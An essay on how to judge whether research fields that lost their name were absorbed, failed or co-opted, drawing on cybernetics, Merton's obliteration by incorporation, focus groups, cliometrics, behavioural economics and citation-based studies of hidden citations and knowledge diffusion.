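# Absorbed or failed: how to judge research fields that no longer exist under their own name

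## What dissolves when a research field loses its name

A research field is a group of researchers who share a name, institutions, questions, methods and claims. Phrenology, the nineteenth-century doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals a person's character, lost its scientific standing because its central claim was false. Invariant theory, a branch of nineteenth-century algebra that studies expressions unchanged by transformations of their variables, faded as a specialty while other mathematicians went on using much of it. The two endings look alike from outside, because in both cases professorships go to people who call themselves something else and students stop hearing the field's name. The difference matters to historians and to anyone who funds or joins a young field. The question now also arises in AI alignment, the research on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers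 or users intend, because parts of that work now count as ordinary machine learning.

Cybernetics shows how hard it is to tell whether a field was absorbed or failed. In 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener named this science of control and communication in animals and machines, and in the 1950s and 1960s its proponents hoped it would become a universal science. In the broadcast lecture *What ever happened to cybernetics*, Peter Asaro (2007) said the field seemed to have disappeared altogether, although people everywhere talked of cyberculture and cyberspace. He described its presence in science and culture as "seemingly invisible yet ubiquitous".

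Cybernetics may have failed, it may have succeeded so well that scientists now take its results for granted, or it may never have disappeared, and there is some evidence for each view. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the notebook entry *Cybernetics* (1996), granted that people did a lot of good science under that name but judged that "it just doesn't seem to hold together". Dubberly and Pangaro (2015), in *How cybernetics connects computing, counterculture, and design*, support the second view. They write that the field peaked about 1970 and crashed, that many other fields absorbed its ideas and forgot where they came from, and that its resulting lack of a home was "one effect of a successful multidisciplinary approach". Pangaro is himself a cybernetician, so this is a sympathetic reading. There are also signs that the field never disappeared. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Cyberneticians'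 Archives* page still points visitors to collections of papers and a podcast, and Danta (2024), in *Cybernetic Snacks*, set the readings for a session on the Australian National University's cybernetics site.

These answers conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different parts of the field.

### The parts of a field

A field's name can outlive nearly everything else about it. Shalizi remarks that marketers find the prefix "cyber" indispensable, and nobody needs a theory of feedback to use it. Engineers, by contrast, have kept the work but mostly dropped the name. Glanville's *Invisibility and Silence* describes university departments and companies worldwide that build control systems, for uses such as bionic legs and more economical aeroplanes, and rarely call the work cybernetics.

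Institutions can last while their content narrows. In *A Cybernetic Musing*, Glanville describes the engineer Kevin Warwick's university department of cybernetics as "essentially concerned with advanced control systems", a view of the subject he finds limited and somewhat old-fashioned. Glanville belonged to a later wing of the movement, which counted the observer as part of any system under study, so his complaint is partly a disagreement about what the substance of cybernetics was. The same kind of disagreement arises whenever somebody claims that a surviving institution has lost its purpose.

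Researchers take their training with them when they move. Shalizi notes that Manuel Blum, a computer scientist at Shalizi's own university, had been a student of Warren McCulloch, one of the founders of cybernetics. Shalizi had not known this. A career like Blum's can carry habits of thought from one field to another without any department's name reflecting it.

Methods move to other fields most easily, judging from Shalizi's best example. *Spikes*, a book by Fred Rieke and colleagues on how nerve cells encode information, would once have counted as a masterwork of biological cybernetics. Shalizi describes it as good neuroscience that happens to use information theory and system identification (fitting mathematical models to a system's measured inputs and outputs).

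The questions and claims of cybernetics fared worse. Its founding question was whether animals, machines and societies share one set of principles of control. Shalizi answers that the similarities are real but very general, such as "feedback exists" and "a controller needs a channel of information", and that the mechanisms differ on close inspection. He adds that animals also manage some control without feedback. On this account, the tools survived but the universal claim did not. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who still expects a general science of communication and control to deliver more.

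With the parts laid out, four terms can have fixed meanings.

**Dissolution** is the loss of a field's name and its institutions, such as departments, journals and societies, whatever happens to its ideas. Observers can usually date it, at least roughly. Asaro, in *An historical essay on cybernetics*, puts the slow dissolution of cybernetics in the 1970s. *An organization needs to constantly reflect on itself*, a 2026 interview with Anna-Verena Nosthoff, who has written a history of the criticism of cybernetics, gives the same decade and adds that the discipline disappeared just as its impact began to unfold.

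**Absorption** is dissolution in which host fields (those that take up the ideas, methods or people) keep using a substantial part of what the dissolved field produced. **Failure** is dissolution in which the field's claims were refuted or its work was dropped without lasting use. Work may be dropped through bad luck, such as a loss of funding, in which case its abandonment is little evidence of whether it was sound. **Co-optation** is the adoption of a field's name or standing without the substance its researchers argued for. It does not require dissolution, since the name may still be in wide use.

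These definitions are hard to apply because "substantial" has no natural threshold, and because a field's main claim can be refuted while its methods survive, which satisfies half of one definition and all of another. It is therefore safer to judge each part of a field separately than to judge the whole. For cybernetics, a defensible first entry would list the methods as absorbed, the universal claim as unfulfilled and the "cyber-" prefix as co-opted. Even the absorption of the methods is open to doubt. Shalizi originally wrote that the useful ideas were in common use wherever they applied, but in 2021 he added that this had been "overly optimistic".

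### Two measures of success

Sociologists who study new research movements have mostly measured the parts that dissolve when a field loses its name. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) set out to explain when such movements emerge, gain prestige and "achieve some level of institutional stability". They define a scientific or intellectual movement as an organised collective effort to change how some part of the intellectual world works, against the normal expectations of the people in it. Women's studies, which gained degree programmes in the 1970s, is an example.

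*Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014) lists the theory's four propositions. A movement is more likely to arise when high-status people are unhappy with the prevailing ideas. It is more likely to succeed when it can get funding, jobs and prestige, when its members have places to meet possible recruits regularly, and when it presents its ideas in terms of what people in existing fields already care about. The propositions came from a selection of cases and were meant as a starting point, so they are not a tested law. In the interview, Frickel thinks it is largely a mistake to believe that the best new ideas drive science. In his view, ideas have to be good, but they also need champions who build alliances for them.

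If he is even partly right, whether a field keeps its name depends heavily on organisation and is therefore weak evidence of whether its ideas were good. Frickel and Gross also hold that movements exist for finite periods, so an ending is not in itself a defeat. Their measure of success lacks a separate record of what happened to the ideas.

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson separated the fate of a protest group from the fate of its cause. Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, quotes his two tests. The first is whether the group's antagonists come to accept it as "a valid spokesman for a legitimate set of interests". The second is whether the people it speaks for gain new advantages during the challenge or its aftermath. A union that wins higher wages from an employer who still refuses to bargain with it passes only the second test. A group can pass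 both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither, and each outcome has a rough counterpart in research.

| Gamson's outcome | Group accepted? | New advantages? | Nearest counterpart for a research field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | The field is established and others use its results |
| Preemption | No | Yes | Absorption in which the source drops out of view |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | The name or standing survives without the substance |
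| Collapse | No | No | Failure |

Gamson studied 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. According to *What Works* (Fuller, 2005), he drew them at random from hundreds, and 49% won most or all of the advantages they sought. Those 26 groups were cases of full response or preemption, and the other 27 were cases of co-optation or collapse. Gamson himself got little out of these four categories. Giugni points out that Gamson's statistical analysis hardly uses them and treats acceptance and new advantages separately.

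The preemption row is the useful one for research fields. A historian who looks only for departments and societies will record a preempted field as a collapse, because its members were left with nothing that bears its name. Absorption is somewhat broader than preemption, since host fields may hire a dissolved field's members and honour its founders.

Other parts of the scheme transfer badly. A protest group faces an antagonist who can grant or refuse its demands, but no one can grant a research field its claims, and a false claim stays false however many allies it has. A protest group also states beforehand what it wants. Host fields often take something the dissolved field regarded as a by-product and leave what it cared about, so "new advantages" splits into two outcomes, use of the field's material and achievement of its goal. Gamson could look at a challenge and its aftermath, but a research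 method may lie unused for decades before another field picks it up, so a verdict of failure is always provisional to that extent.

The objections that sociologists raised against Gamson apply almost unchanged to research fields. Giugni reports that the sociologist Morris Zelditch objected that the cases were not independent, since one group's success could depend on the fate of another. This problem is worse for research fields, which constantly borrow from each other. A more serious problem is establishing what caused a group's success. Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's data in 1980 and found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success; he proposed that broad national crises mattered instead. Giugni calls this the strongest threat to Gamson's results, though other reanalyses of the same 53 groups supported Gamson, and the dispute was largely about method. Kolb, in *Protest and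 Opportunities*, explains that such disputes are hard to settle because interest groups, parties, the media and public opinion all affect the same outcome as the movement. In research, the equivalent difficulty is that the host field might have reached the idea anyway, for example through a new instrument or a discovery of its own.

Gamson found that protest groups that wanted to replace their opponents did worse than those that wanted concessions, and two of the later reanalyses found the same. Research fields may follow a similar pattern, because a field that presents itself as a universal science is in effect asking the existing disciplines to give way, unlike one that offers them a tool. Asaro's lecture raised the related possibility that the universal ambitions of cybernetics contributed to its decline. But the protest data come from labour and political conflict in one country, so they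 are only a reason to look for the same pattern in research fields.

### What the classification changes

Nobody has properly counted how often research fields end in each of these ways. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel said he wanted to study the rise and decline of movements over long periods and was still working out how to identify and code them systematically. The following numbers are therefore invented, only to show how much depends on the labels.

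Suppose an observer follows 30 young fields for fifty years. Ten survive under their own names and 20 dissolve. If only survival counts as success, the success rate is 10 out of 30, or 33%. Now suppose host fields absorbed 8 of the 20. If absorption also counts as success, the rate rises to 18 out of 30, or 60%, and only 12 of the 20 dissolved fields count as failures, instead of all of them. The fields' histories are the same in both calculations, but a funder who reads the first figure may conclude that new fields are a poor bet, and one who reads the second may conclude the opposite.

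The correction can also go too far. Suppose that in 3 of the 8 cases the host fields had worked out the ideas independently of the dissolved field. Then 15 fields count as successes, or 50%. If 2 of the 10 survivors have also kept a name and a building but no longer do anything their founders would recognise, the count falls to 13, or 43%. With so few fields, each relabelling moves the rate by more than three percentage points, and the people best placed to do the relabelling are often former members with a reputation at stake.

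Four questions help check these adjustments. The first is whether other fields still use the material, which separates absorption from failure. Answering it requires evidence of use, since only a familiar word may remain. The second is whether the material came from this field, or whether the host fields got it elsewhere or would soon have found it themselves. The third is whether anyone reached the field's goal, since engineers can use a method every day while the problem that prompted it stays unsolved. The fourth is what the host fields left behind, which may include both errors they were right to drop and good questions that no field now studies.

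## How ideas pass into other fields and lose their source

People who use an idea often stop naming its source, which makes it harder to find out whether other fields still use a dissolved field's material and whether they got it from that field. An idea usually passes through several steps between the researcher who proposes it and a user who has never heard of that researcher, and some information about its origin is lost at each step.

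Usually, a graduate trained in one field first takes a job in another, as Manuel Blum did when he went from McCulloch's cybernetics to computer science. New colleagues can then learn a method from the graduate without reading the papers behind it. The method becomes a tool when somebody writes it down as a recipe or programs it into software, so that others can apply it without following the argument that justified it. An economist can run a regression (a statistical fit of one quantity to others) by typing a single command, without needing to cite a source.

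Textbook authors spread the idea further, but they arrange results in the order that is easiest to learn, which is rarely the order of discovery. Readers then cite the textbook instead of the original work. Researchers in the host field may also rename the idea to fit their own vocabulary, so a search for the old term finds nothing. Relabeling can also hide a field's successes, as in the "AI effect", where people stop calling a technique AI once it works. Eventually, authors stop citing the source. Some still mention the discovery without a reference (a hidden citation), and others use it without mentioning it.

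The order varies, and an idea can skip a step. People can stop citing the source of an idea even when everyone who uses it is honest. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known explanation of why this happens.

### Obliteration by incorporation

Merton (1988) argued in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* that scientists establish ownership of a discovery by giving it away through publication, and that their basic reward is recognition from their peers. A reference therefore leads readers to the source and also gives its author a small amount of recognition. Using someone's work without a reference normally counts as plagiarism.

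In obliteration by incorporation, the sources of ideas, methods or findings disappear through "their being anonymously incorporated in current canonical knowledge". This looks like plagiarism but has an innocent cause. Merton thought many of these debts only seem unacknowledged, because informed colleagues recognise the source without a footnote.

Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, quotes a fuller account that Merton gave in 1987. At first, everyone who uses an idea knows and names its source. Later users know the source so well that they assume their readers do too, and they leave it out to avoid stating the obvious. Some readers do not know it. People tend to credit an idea to whoever introduced them to it, so these readers mistake the person who passed it on for the originator, even though nobody has claimed anything false.

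Ideas probably lose their source faster when they pass between fields than when they stay within one. If a sociologist omits a reference to a famous sociologist, most colleagues can fill it in, but if an engineer borrows the same idea without a reference, the source is lost at once because the readers never knew it. Merton's reassurance about informed colleagues therefore applies least to the fields considered here, because the people who would recognize the source belong to a field that is itself disappearing.

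The evidence favours dating the term to the enlarged 1968 edition of Merton's *Social Theory and Social Structure*, though writers often date it to the first edition of 1949. Merton cites pages 25 to 38 of the 1968 edition for his first discussion of the term, both in *This Week's Citation Classic* (Merton, 1980) and in his 1988 essay. According to the publisher's description, reproduced in *Major Works by Robert K. Merton*, that edition added two new essays, nearly 75 pages long, to the complete text of 1957, the first on the history of sociological theory and the second on "theories of the middle range". *Robert K. Merton in His Own Words* places a passage on middle-range theory at page 39, so the cited pages almost certainly belong to the first new essay and were not in the 1949 book. Merton may have used the phrase somewhere else shortly before 1968.

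Merton was careful about how much obliteration could explain. When asked in 1980 why people still cited his book after thirty years, he suggested that obliteration might be rarer in the social sciences than in the natural sciences, but added that nobody knew whether this was so and that he had explained "one unknown by another". The sociologist Calhoun (2010), in *On Merton's Legacy and Contemporary Sociology*, thinks that obliteration happened to Merton himself, since many of his contributions passed into sociology's everyday practice without attribution. Merton coined the terms "role model" and "self-fulfilling prophecy".

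### The focus group

Merton suspected that people had also forgotten the source of another of his contributions. In November 1941 his colleague Paul Lazarsfeld took him to watch a group of people being interviewed about wartime propaganda. Lazarsfeld's interviewers asked stiff, leading questions. Merton replaced these with a looser style he had learned while interviewing homeless people in Boston for a government work programme. They called this the focused group interview, and Merton published an article on the technique in 1946 and a book in 1956, both with co-authors. Lazarsfeld's students and co-workers meanwhile took it into market research, where it flourished as the "focus group".

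Market researchers and social scientists had little contact. When Morgan and a colleague reintroduced focus groups to social science in 1984, they called the technique new and credited it to marketing. Merton corrected them in 1987 and suggested that the mistake might be due to obliteration by incorporation, in which an idea becomes so widely used that people stop citing its source.

Morgan later tested that proposal by counting citations, and it failed. Merton's work on the technique had drawn only about four citations a year from 1946 to 1986, so it had few to lose. After 1990, when obliteration should have been complete, the number rose steeply. Morgan concludes that the work was a "sleeping" source that later researchers rediscovered, partly because Merton himself wrote in to complain.

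The textbooks that revived the technique fit Merton's account much better. In the earliest five-year period Morgan examined, more than 70% of the articles that mentioned focus groups also cited one of a short list of books on the method. In the most recent period fewer than 25% did, although more than 5,000 articles a year now mention the technique. Morgan wrote one of the listed books, so some of the lost citations would have been to his own work. His figures probably overstate the loss somewhat, because an article that cites only a newer manual outside the list is counted as citing no book on the method.

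As focus groups spread to other fields, Merton's restriction on their use dropped out along with the credit to him. He meant the groups to supply hypotheses, which a survey would then have to check. Many researchers now treat the groups' answers as findings in themselves. Morgan considers the restriction old-fashioned, and he may be right, but people who learn the method from a manual or a marketing firm may never find out that its inventor set it.

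### Economic history

In economic history, the researchers themselves have moved towards a host field, rather than a single technique such as the focus group. Economic historians in American universities have always worked in departments of either history or economics. From the late 1950s, some of those in economics departments began to apply economic theory and statistics to the past, an approach known as cliometrics. The field has not dissolved, since it still has its name, journals and societies, and the change is easier to measure while it is still happening.

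*The integration of economic history into economics* (Margo 2018) measures that integration in two ways. Margo first searched five academic journals for terms such as "regression", "coefficient" and "standard error". His index divides the number of items that contain any of these terms by the number that contain either one of them or the word "table", so it runs from 0 to 1. In the early 1950s the index was close to zero for the *Journal of Economic History* and for a leading journal of labour economics. The labour journal reached the level of the *American Economic Review*, his general journal for comparison, by the mid-1970s. The index for the *Journal of Economic History* began to rise around 1960 but was still below that of the general journal when the series ended in 2009. The *Journal of Economic History* printed only 16 pieces that used regression in the 1960s, typically with the details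 in a footnote.

He then used CVs to see where prominent economic historians published in the ten years after their doctorates.

| Doctorate | People | Articles in economics journals | Articles in economic history journals | Wrote a scholarly book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–69 | 14 | 36.3% | 50.3% | 81% |
| 1970s | 17 | 25.8% | 53.2% | 76% |
| 1980s | 9 | 40.5% | 42.2% | 67% |
| 1990s | 6 | 39.4% | 43.8% | 50% |
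| 2000s | 9 | 75.2% | 19.8% | 22% |

The shares of articles changed only moderately across five decades of doctorates, then jumped in the last group. That group has only nine people, so a few productive authors could account for much of the jump. The selection also changed. Nearly everyone in the earliest group qualified as prominent by serving as president of the Economic History Association. Six of the nine in the last group qualified because a leading economics department or business school had given them tenure, and such departments reward articles in economics journals.

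Margo's other sample largely resolves this worry. It consists of people whom the Association's presidents chose to run its annual dissertation sessions. Among them, the share of articles in economics journals rose from 25.2% for those who earned doctorates in the 1990s to 58.4% for those who earned them in the 2000s. The increase looks real, though its exact size is uncertain.

Margo attributes the slow start to how universities promote people. Senior professors decide who gets tenure, and they apply standards formed when they were young. In the 1950s economists began to want historical evidence on growth, partly to test new theories and partly because Western governments wanted to advise poor countries during the Cold War. Young economic historians with mathematical training could supply it, but they also had to satisfy older colleagues who valued books and archives. Those who managed both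 got tenure and later judged the next generation, which produced more technical work. Labour economists changed faster because they had fewer such older colleagues to satisfy.

This model predicts a steady drift, and Margo concedes that the sudden break after 2000 does not fit it well. He adds that by then the founders of cliometrics were retiring and economists who studied development and growth had become interested in history.

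He thinks integration was good for economic historians, who gained jobs, pay and influence, but he also lists losses. The early cliometricians were generalists who wrote textbooks on the whole of American economic history, and their successors have little reason to. In the early 1980s, Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Stanford and Yale all required doctoral students in economics to take a course in economic history. Chicago and MIT have since dropped the requirement. Historians lost interest in cliometrics from the mid-1970s, partly because of a bitter dispute over a cliometric study of American slavery and partly because the work had become too technical for them. Some who felt displaced or disparaged took their work to business history.

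Margo connects this separation with a newer movement called the history of capitalism. Its members write about slavery and other subjects that cliometricians have long studied, but they mostly ignore the cliometricians' methods and results. Cliometricians who have checked this literature report many errors. Margo, who is a cliometrician and appears in his own sample, calls the example controversial. The historians he criticises have won prizes and tenure in leading history departments, so their colleagues evidently judge the work differently.

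### Behavioural economics

In economic history, the smaller field did most of the adjusting, but behavioural economists have claimed that in their case the larger field did. They use findings from psychology about how people actually choose, and for decades they defined their work against neoclassical economics, which models people as consistently choosing whatever best serves their preferences. Richard Thaler, who won the 2017 Nobel prize in economics for work in this field, expected the label "behavioural economics" to become unnecessary once all economists used as much psychology as their subject required. According to *We're All Behavioral Economists Now*, a 2017 essay in the magazine *Behavioral Scientist*, economists in both camps were by then making an effort to play down their differences.

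Some economists concluded that standard theory could absorb the psychological factors and that behavioural economics would soon be over. Angner (2019) agreed in *We're all behavioral economists now* that a synthesis was coming, but argued that the combined theory would be behavioural, so the neoclassical economists were the ones who had converted.

A well-known model of impatience shows why the same facts support both readings. In the standard version, a person values a series of payments at x₀ + δx₁ + δ²x₂ and so on, where x₀ is today's payment, x₁ is tomorrow's, and δ is a number slightly below 1. The behavioural version multiplies everything after today by another number, β, also below 1. Suppose β is 0.7 and δ is so close to 1 that it can be ignored. The person then takes $100 today over $120 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $120 feels like $84. But offered $100 in thirty days or $120 in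 thirty-one, the same person chooses to wait, because the two now feel like $70 and $84. When the thirtieth day comes, the person prefers the $100, a reversal that never happens in the standard model.

If β equals 1, the behavioural formula becomes the standard one. Someone who agrees with Angner can argue from this that the neoclassical model is now a special case of a more general behavioural theory, while a sceptic can argue that economists kept their whole framework and added one number.

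*Behavioral economics and the atheoretical style* (2019) is closer to the sceptic. It criticises the practice of capturing psychological forces "by distorting familiar functional forms", and argues that the subject needs more abstract theory if it is to transform economics. Altman (2021), in *Methodological challenges in Behavioural Economics*, objects instead that the approach pioneered by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky keeps neoclassical norms of decision-making as the standard, because it describes how people persistently deviate from them. He compares it with older and rival approaches, including Herbert Simon's work on bounded rationality, the study of how people decide with limited information and computing power. If he is right, economists most readily accepted the version that required them to change the least.

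The question was still open when the philosopher and economist Don Ross (2023) disputed what he called Angner's "widely retailed announcement of the triumph of the revolution".

### A new practice or a new topic

This dispute rests on a distinction that applies to any absorbed field. The host field may change its own practice, so that all its members work differently, or it may add a topic that some members study while the rest carry on as before. Researchers in the host field who have no interest in the absorbed field's subject provide the test. If behavioural economics has changed practice, a tax specialist who never reads psychology should still have to defend the assumption that taxpayers notice a tax, whereas if it is only a topic, she can leave that to colleagues who study behavioural economics.

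By this test economic history has mostly become a topic, with some exceptions. Margo credits Christina Romer with showing that macroeconomists had gone astray because they had forgotten how the historical figures they relied on were produced, which gives anyone who uses such figures reason to work differently. The most ambitious attempt to change practice had a mixed result. Douglass North, one of the founders of cliometrics, wanted economic history to reform economics by making it take account of institutions such as laws and property rights. Economists eventually accepted that institutions matter, but the tools that let them study institutions came from game theory, which they had developed themselves. Economic history therefore deserves less credit for the change than the outcome suggests.

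The distinction also separates two forecasts that sound alike. Thaler expected behavioural economics to lose its name because every economist would be doing it. Margo, taking up a question that Romer raised in 1994, imagines economic history losing its name because labour economists, macroeconomists and others each keep the pieces of history they find useful. Topics that no subfield finds useful would then disappear from economics, an example of what philosophers of science call Kuhn loss. In both forecasts, the field's name disappears while its material fills the host journals. Margo's figure of 75.2% cannot be used to distinguish them, because it measures how far economic historians have met the standards of economics journals, not whether those standards have changed. Host departments' requirements for students outside the specialty are better evidence, and in economic history at least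 two leading departments now require less than they did.

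## Measuring use after the citations stop

Citations to an idea fall when researchers abandon it, but also when it becomes so familiar that authors stop naming its source. Citation counts alone therefore cannot show whether a field failed or was absorbed.

It also helps to count every paper that mentions the idea, as Morgan did for focus groups. The counts below are invented to show why comparing the two numbers matters.

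| | Papers that mention the idea | Of these, papers that cite its source | Share that cite | Papers that mention it without citing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea A, first decade | 400 | 240 | 60% | 160 |
| Idea A, third decade | 600 | 90 | 15% | 510 |
| Idea B, first decade | 400 | 240 | 60% | 160 |
| Idea B, third decade | 150 | 90 | 60% | 60 |

Both ideas lost 62.5% of their citations, so a citation database would show the same decline for each. But 50% more papers now mention idea A than before, while idea B has lost most of its users.

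### Hidden citations

The last column of the table counts hidden citations. Meng, Varol and Barabási (2024), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, counted them automatically across much of physics. The difficult part is deciding which phrase stands for which discovery, and they based this on how physicists themselves cite.

The researchers took the 9,999 most cited papers in their collection and recorded the phrases that other authors wrote just before citing them. This gave about 3.6 million pairs of a phrase and a cited paper. They sorted the pairs into 2,000 topics with a topic model, a statistical method that groups items that tend to occur together. A phrase became a topic's "catchphrase" if at least 95% of its occurrences fell within that topic. A paper became "foundational" if it accounted for at least 5% of the topic's pairs.

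One example is the phrase "quantum discord", which names a kind of correlation between quantum systems. Of its 1,919 occurrences, 1,916 fell within one topic, and a single paper from 2001 accounted for 2,091 of that topic's 9,742 pairs, or about 21%, so both the phrase and the paper met the criteria. The researchers then searched the full text of 708,484 physics papers and counted a hidden citation whenever a paper contained "quantum discord" but did not cite the 2001 paper. As a check, they asked two specialists to name the most fundamental paper for ten topics each, and the program had already picked out 18 of the 20.

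Meng and colleagues report 343 physics topics with hidden citations in their main text and 353 in their supplement. On average, a foundational paper had 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one. They call their figures for individual papers provisional because they had to use a formula to divide each topic's hidden citations among its foundational papers. A few extreme cases also seem to raise the average. The 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast, had 8.8 hidden citations for every explicit one. The trend across all topics implies only about 1,000 hidden citations for a topic with 5,000 explicit ones.

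The chance that a paper mentioning a topic also cites a foundational paper fell by about 20% over twenty years. This is a relative fall, according to the supplement's calculation, so a share of 60% would drop to 48%. The figure is based on the 127 topics whose history the researchers could follow from the start, which excludes any topic founded before 1991, when their archive of papers begins.

This fall is much too small to explain what happened to idea A. If mentions stay level, citations drop by only 20%, and if mentions grow by a quarter, citations do not drop at all. When a field loses most of its citations within twenty years, it has probably lost users too, unless its users stopped citing their sources much faster than in these physics topics, as happened with the books on focus groups.

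The more papers mentioned a topic, the less likely each was to cite a foundational paper on it (a correlation of −0.611). The topic's fame, measured by its number of explicit citations, was almost unrelated to that likelihood (0.016). The first correlation may be partly arithmetic, because the number of mentions is also the denominator of the share that cite. A phrase that turns up in many loosely related papers will have both more mentions and a lower share.

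Much of the missing credit can still be traced. About 60% of hidden citations came from papers that cited another work, often a review or an application, that in turn cited a foundational paper. When Meng and colleagues counted these second-hand references as citations, the chance of citing rose over time instead of falling. They attribute the rise to the growing number of works that cite the foundational papers, which gives later authors more to choose from. A historian who follows the references one step back will often reach a source that the ordinary count misses.

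### Where the phrase fails

The method needs a phrase that points to one source. "Quantum mechanics" is too general. "Schrödinger equation" also fails, even though its origin is well known, because physicists who use the phrase now cite so many recent papers that the data no longer show a link to the 1926 original. Meng and colleagues also deleted all single words at the start, because most were too common to be informative. That step would remove "feedback", which would probably fail the later tests too. The method therefore works worst for the most thoroughly absorbed ideas, and its totals are likely to be too low.

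A search for a dissolved field's own terms can also miss ideas that others named later, and later naming seems to be common. For 78.8% of the 880 foundational papers, the catchphrase appears in neither the title nor the abstract, which suggests that later researchers chose it.

A mention is also weaker evidence than a use. Meng and colleagues measured the tone of sentences about one well-known topic in string theory. About 70% were neutral, whether or not the paper cited a foundational work, and roughly nine in ten of the rest were positive. But physicists had already accepted that idea, whereas authors can keep mentioning a refuted doctrine such as phrenology for a century, as history or as a warning. A program that counts phrases would record every mention as credit.

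A person who reads each passage can tell the difference. Katherine McCain, whose work Meng and colleagues cite as a forerunner of theirs, searched for such mentions by hand in studies published between 2011 and 2015. She began with "Nash equilibrium", a concept from game theory, and then took up Herbert Simon's "bounded rationality", first in economics journals and later in management and psychology. A study of absorption needs something close to this tracking of one phrase through three disciplines, because an idea may keep its author's name in one host field and lose it in another.

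Her work on bounded rationality in economics is also the source of the figure that roughly 90% of obliteration by incorporation happens in the main text of articles. Meng and colleagues cite that figure as their reason for searching full texts, although it comes from one concept in one discipline. If it holds more widely, searches of titles and abstracts miss most of the evidence. Hand coding is too slow to cover hundreds of topics, so it makes more sense to use it to check a sample of what a program has counted.

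### How far an idea travels

An idea has been absorbed only if people in other fields use it, and counts of mentions do not show who is using it. *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse* (Kang, Danziger and colleagues, 2025) measured how far biomedical findings had spread from the people and topics that produced them.

They gave every paper two positions. Its position in "scientific space" depends on the standard subject headings that indexers attach to medical papers, and its position in "social space" depends on its authors. A neural network turns each set of headings or authors into a list of 100 numbers, so that papers with the same or related entries have similar lists. The distance between two papers is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, so it is 0 when the lists point in the same direction.

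*Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse*, a 2023 preprint by Kang, Danziger and colleagues, compares a 2001 paper on repairing hearts with bone marrow cells to a 2013 review that cites it. The two have only 13% of their combined headings in common, but their similarity in scientific space is 0.844 (a distance of 0.156) because many of the headings they do not share belong to the same area of research.

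The diffusion index is the average distance between a body of work and the papers that cited it in the past two years. A high value in social space means that the people citing the work have few connections to the people who produced it, even through shared collaborators.

Two papers on medical treatments show the contrast that the index is meant to detect. The first, published by Piero Anversa's group in 2002, reported evidence that the heart contains stem cells that might regenerate its muscle after a heart attack. It had 887 citations by the end of 2019, 55.4% of them in the first five years. The distance between the paper and those citing it did not grow measurably in either space over that period. Researchers outside Anversa's network questioned the claim, and other laboratories could not replicate the group's experiments. In 2018, Harvard Medical School and its affiliated hospital recommended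 retracting more than 30 papers because of falsified or fabricated data.

The other paper, from 2000, concerned a mechanism that restrains the immune system, which doctors can now block to treat cancer. Only 11.6% of its 2,469 citations came in the first five years. Over time, the citations tended to come from more distant topics and teams, with a correlation between distance and time of 0.482 for topics and 0.470 for teams. Tasuku Honjo, who led the work, shared a Nobel prize in 2018.

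Kang and colleagues knew how both stories had ended when they chose these papers, so the pair illustrates the index but doesn't test it. The heart research is also not typical of refuted work, since most refuted claims are honest mistakes. It does show that a collapse can hurt sound, related work, because researchers who had studied heart regeneration with more rigorous methods suffered too.

### Forecasting a collapse

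To test the index properly, the researchers applied it to 28,504 biomedical subfields. Each subfield consists of the articles that the medical database PubMed lists as similar to one paper by an eminent American life scientist. The median subfield had 102 articles by the end of 2019, so most are much smaller than a field such as cybernetics and closer to a single research agenda within one.

The study compared each subfield's citations in each year with those two years earlier, then standardised the difference against the subfield's own history. A subfield counted as collapsed if a standardised difference was in the lowest 0.5% of all those calculated and the decline continued on average afterwards. By this rule, 4,480 subfields collapsed, or about 16%.

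Subfields that had spread less were more likely to collapse. The odds of collapse were 74% higher (95% confidence interval 44% to 111%) for subfields one standard deviation below the mean in social-space diffusion than for those one standard deviation above it. The coefficient was −0.277 per standard deviation, so a drop of two standard deviations multiplies the odds by e to the power 0.554, or 1.74. Such a drop would raise a hypothetical 0.4% annual chance of collapse to about 0.7%.

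The index is a weak predictor of whether any single subfield will collapse. By age 20, 90.9% of subfields in the top tenth for social diffusion had avoided collapse, but so had 77.5% of those in the bottom tenth.

The size of the effect also depends on how the subfields are defined. In a robustness check in the preprint, Kang and colleagues defined them by distances in scientific space instead of PubMed's lists. The social coefficient shrank from −0.277 to −0.121, which by the same arithmetic means 27% higher odds instead of 74%. It remained statistically significant, but scientific distance now had the larger coefficient, at −0.258. The finding that limited diffusion precedes collapse therefore looks fairly secure. It looks less certain that social diffusion matters more than scientific diffusion, although the check may be biased toward scientific distance because it uses that measure to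 define the subfields.

A more basic problem is that collapse is defined by citations. Suppose biologists adopt a method from a subfield and start citing a convenient program for it instead of the subfield's articles. Citations to those articles could then fall steeply enough to count as a collapse, even though more people than ever use the method. The 4,480 collapses therefore may not all be failures.

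Counting some absorbed subfields as collapses probably does not explain the main result. Absorbed subfields should have spread widely before their citations fell, so including them would weaken the link between low diffusion and collapse. In the preprint, subfields whose papers looked more likely to contribute to later clinical studies also collapsed less often, as one would expect if many collapses involved work of limited use. But that measure is itself an estimate of future citations, so it is not independent evidence.

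Collapse differs from both refutation and dissolution. Retraction notices had no clear link to collapse after adjusting for the other variables, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. More than 80% of the collapsed subfields later produced papers that acknowledged new grants, with a median of six such grants, so most had not closed down.

Kang and colleagues interpret low diffusion of eminent scientists' findings as a sign that others tried to extend the findings and failed. But their data record citations, so they cannot distinguish a failed attempt from no attempt. An isolated group may be wrong, or it may be working on something few outsiders have tried yet. Kang and colleagues note in their preprint that small, tightly connected groups may be necessary for risky projects at an early stage.

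### Distance without citations

Researchers can also measure diffusion from the words papers use. *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (Berkes and Gaetani, 2026) identified new concepts in biomedical papers and compared the abstracts of the papers that introduced each concept with those of the papers that later adopted it. The difference in wording shows how far the concept has travelled, even when the adopting paper cites no one.

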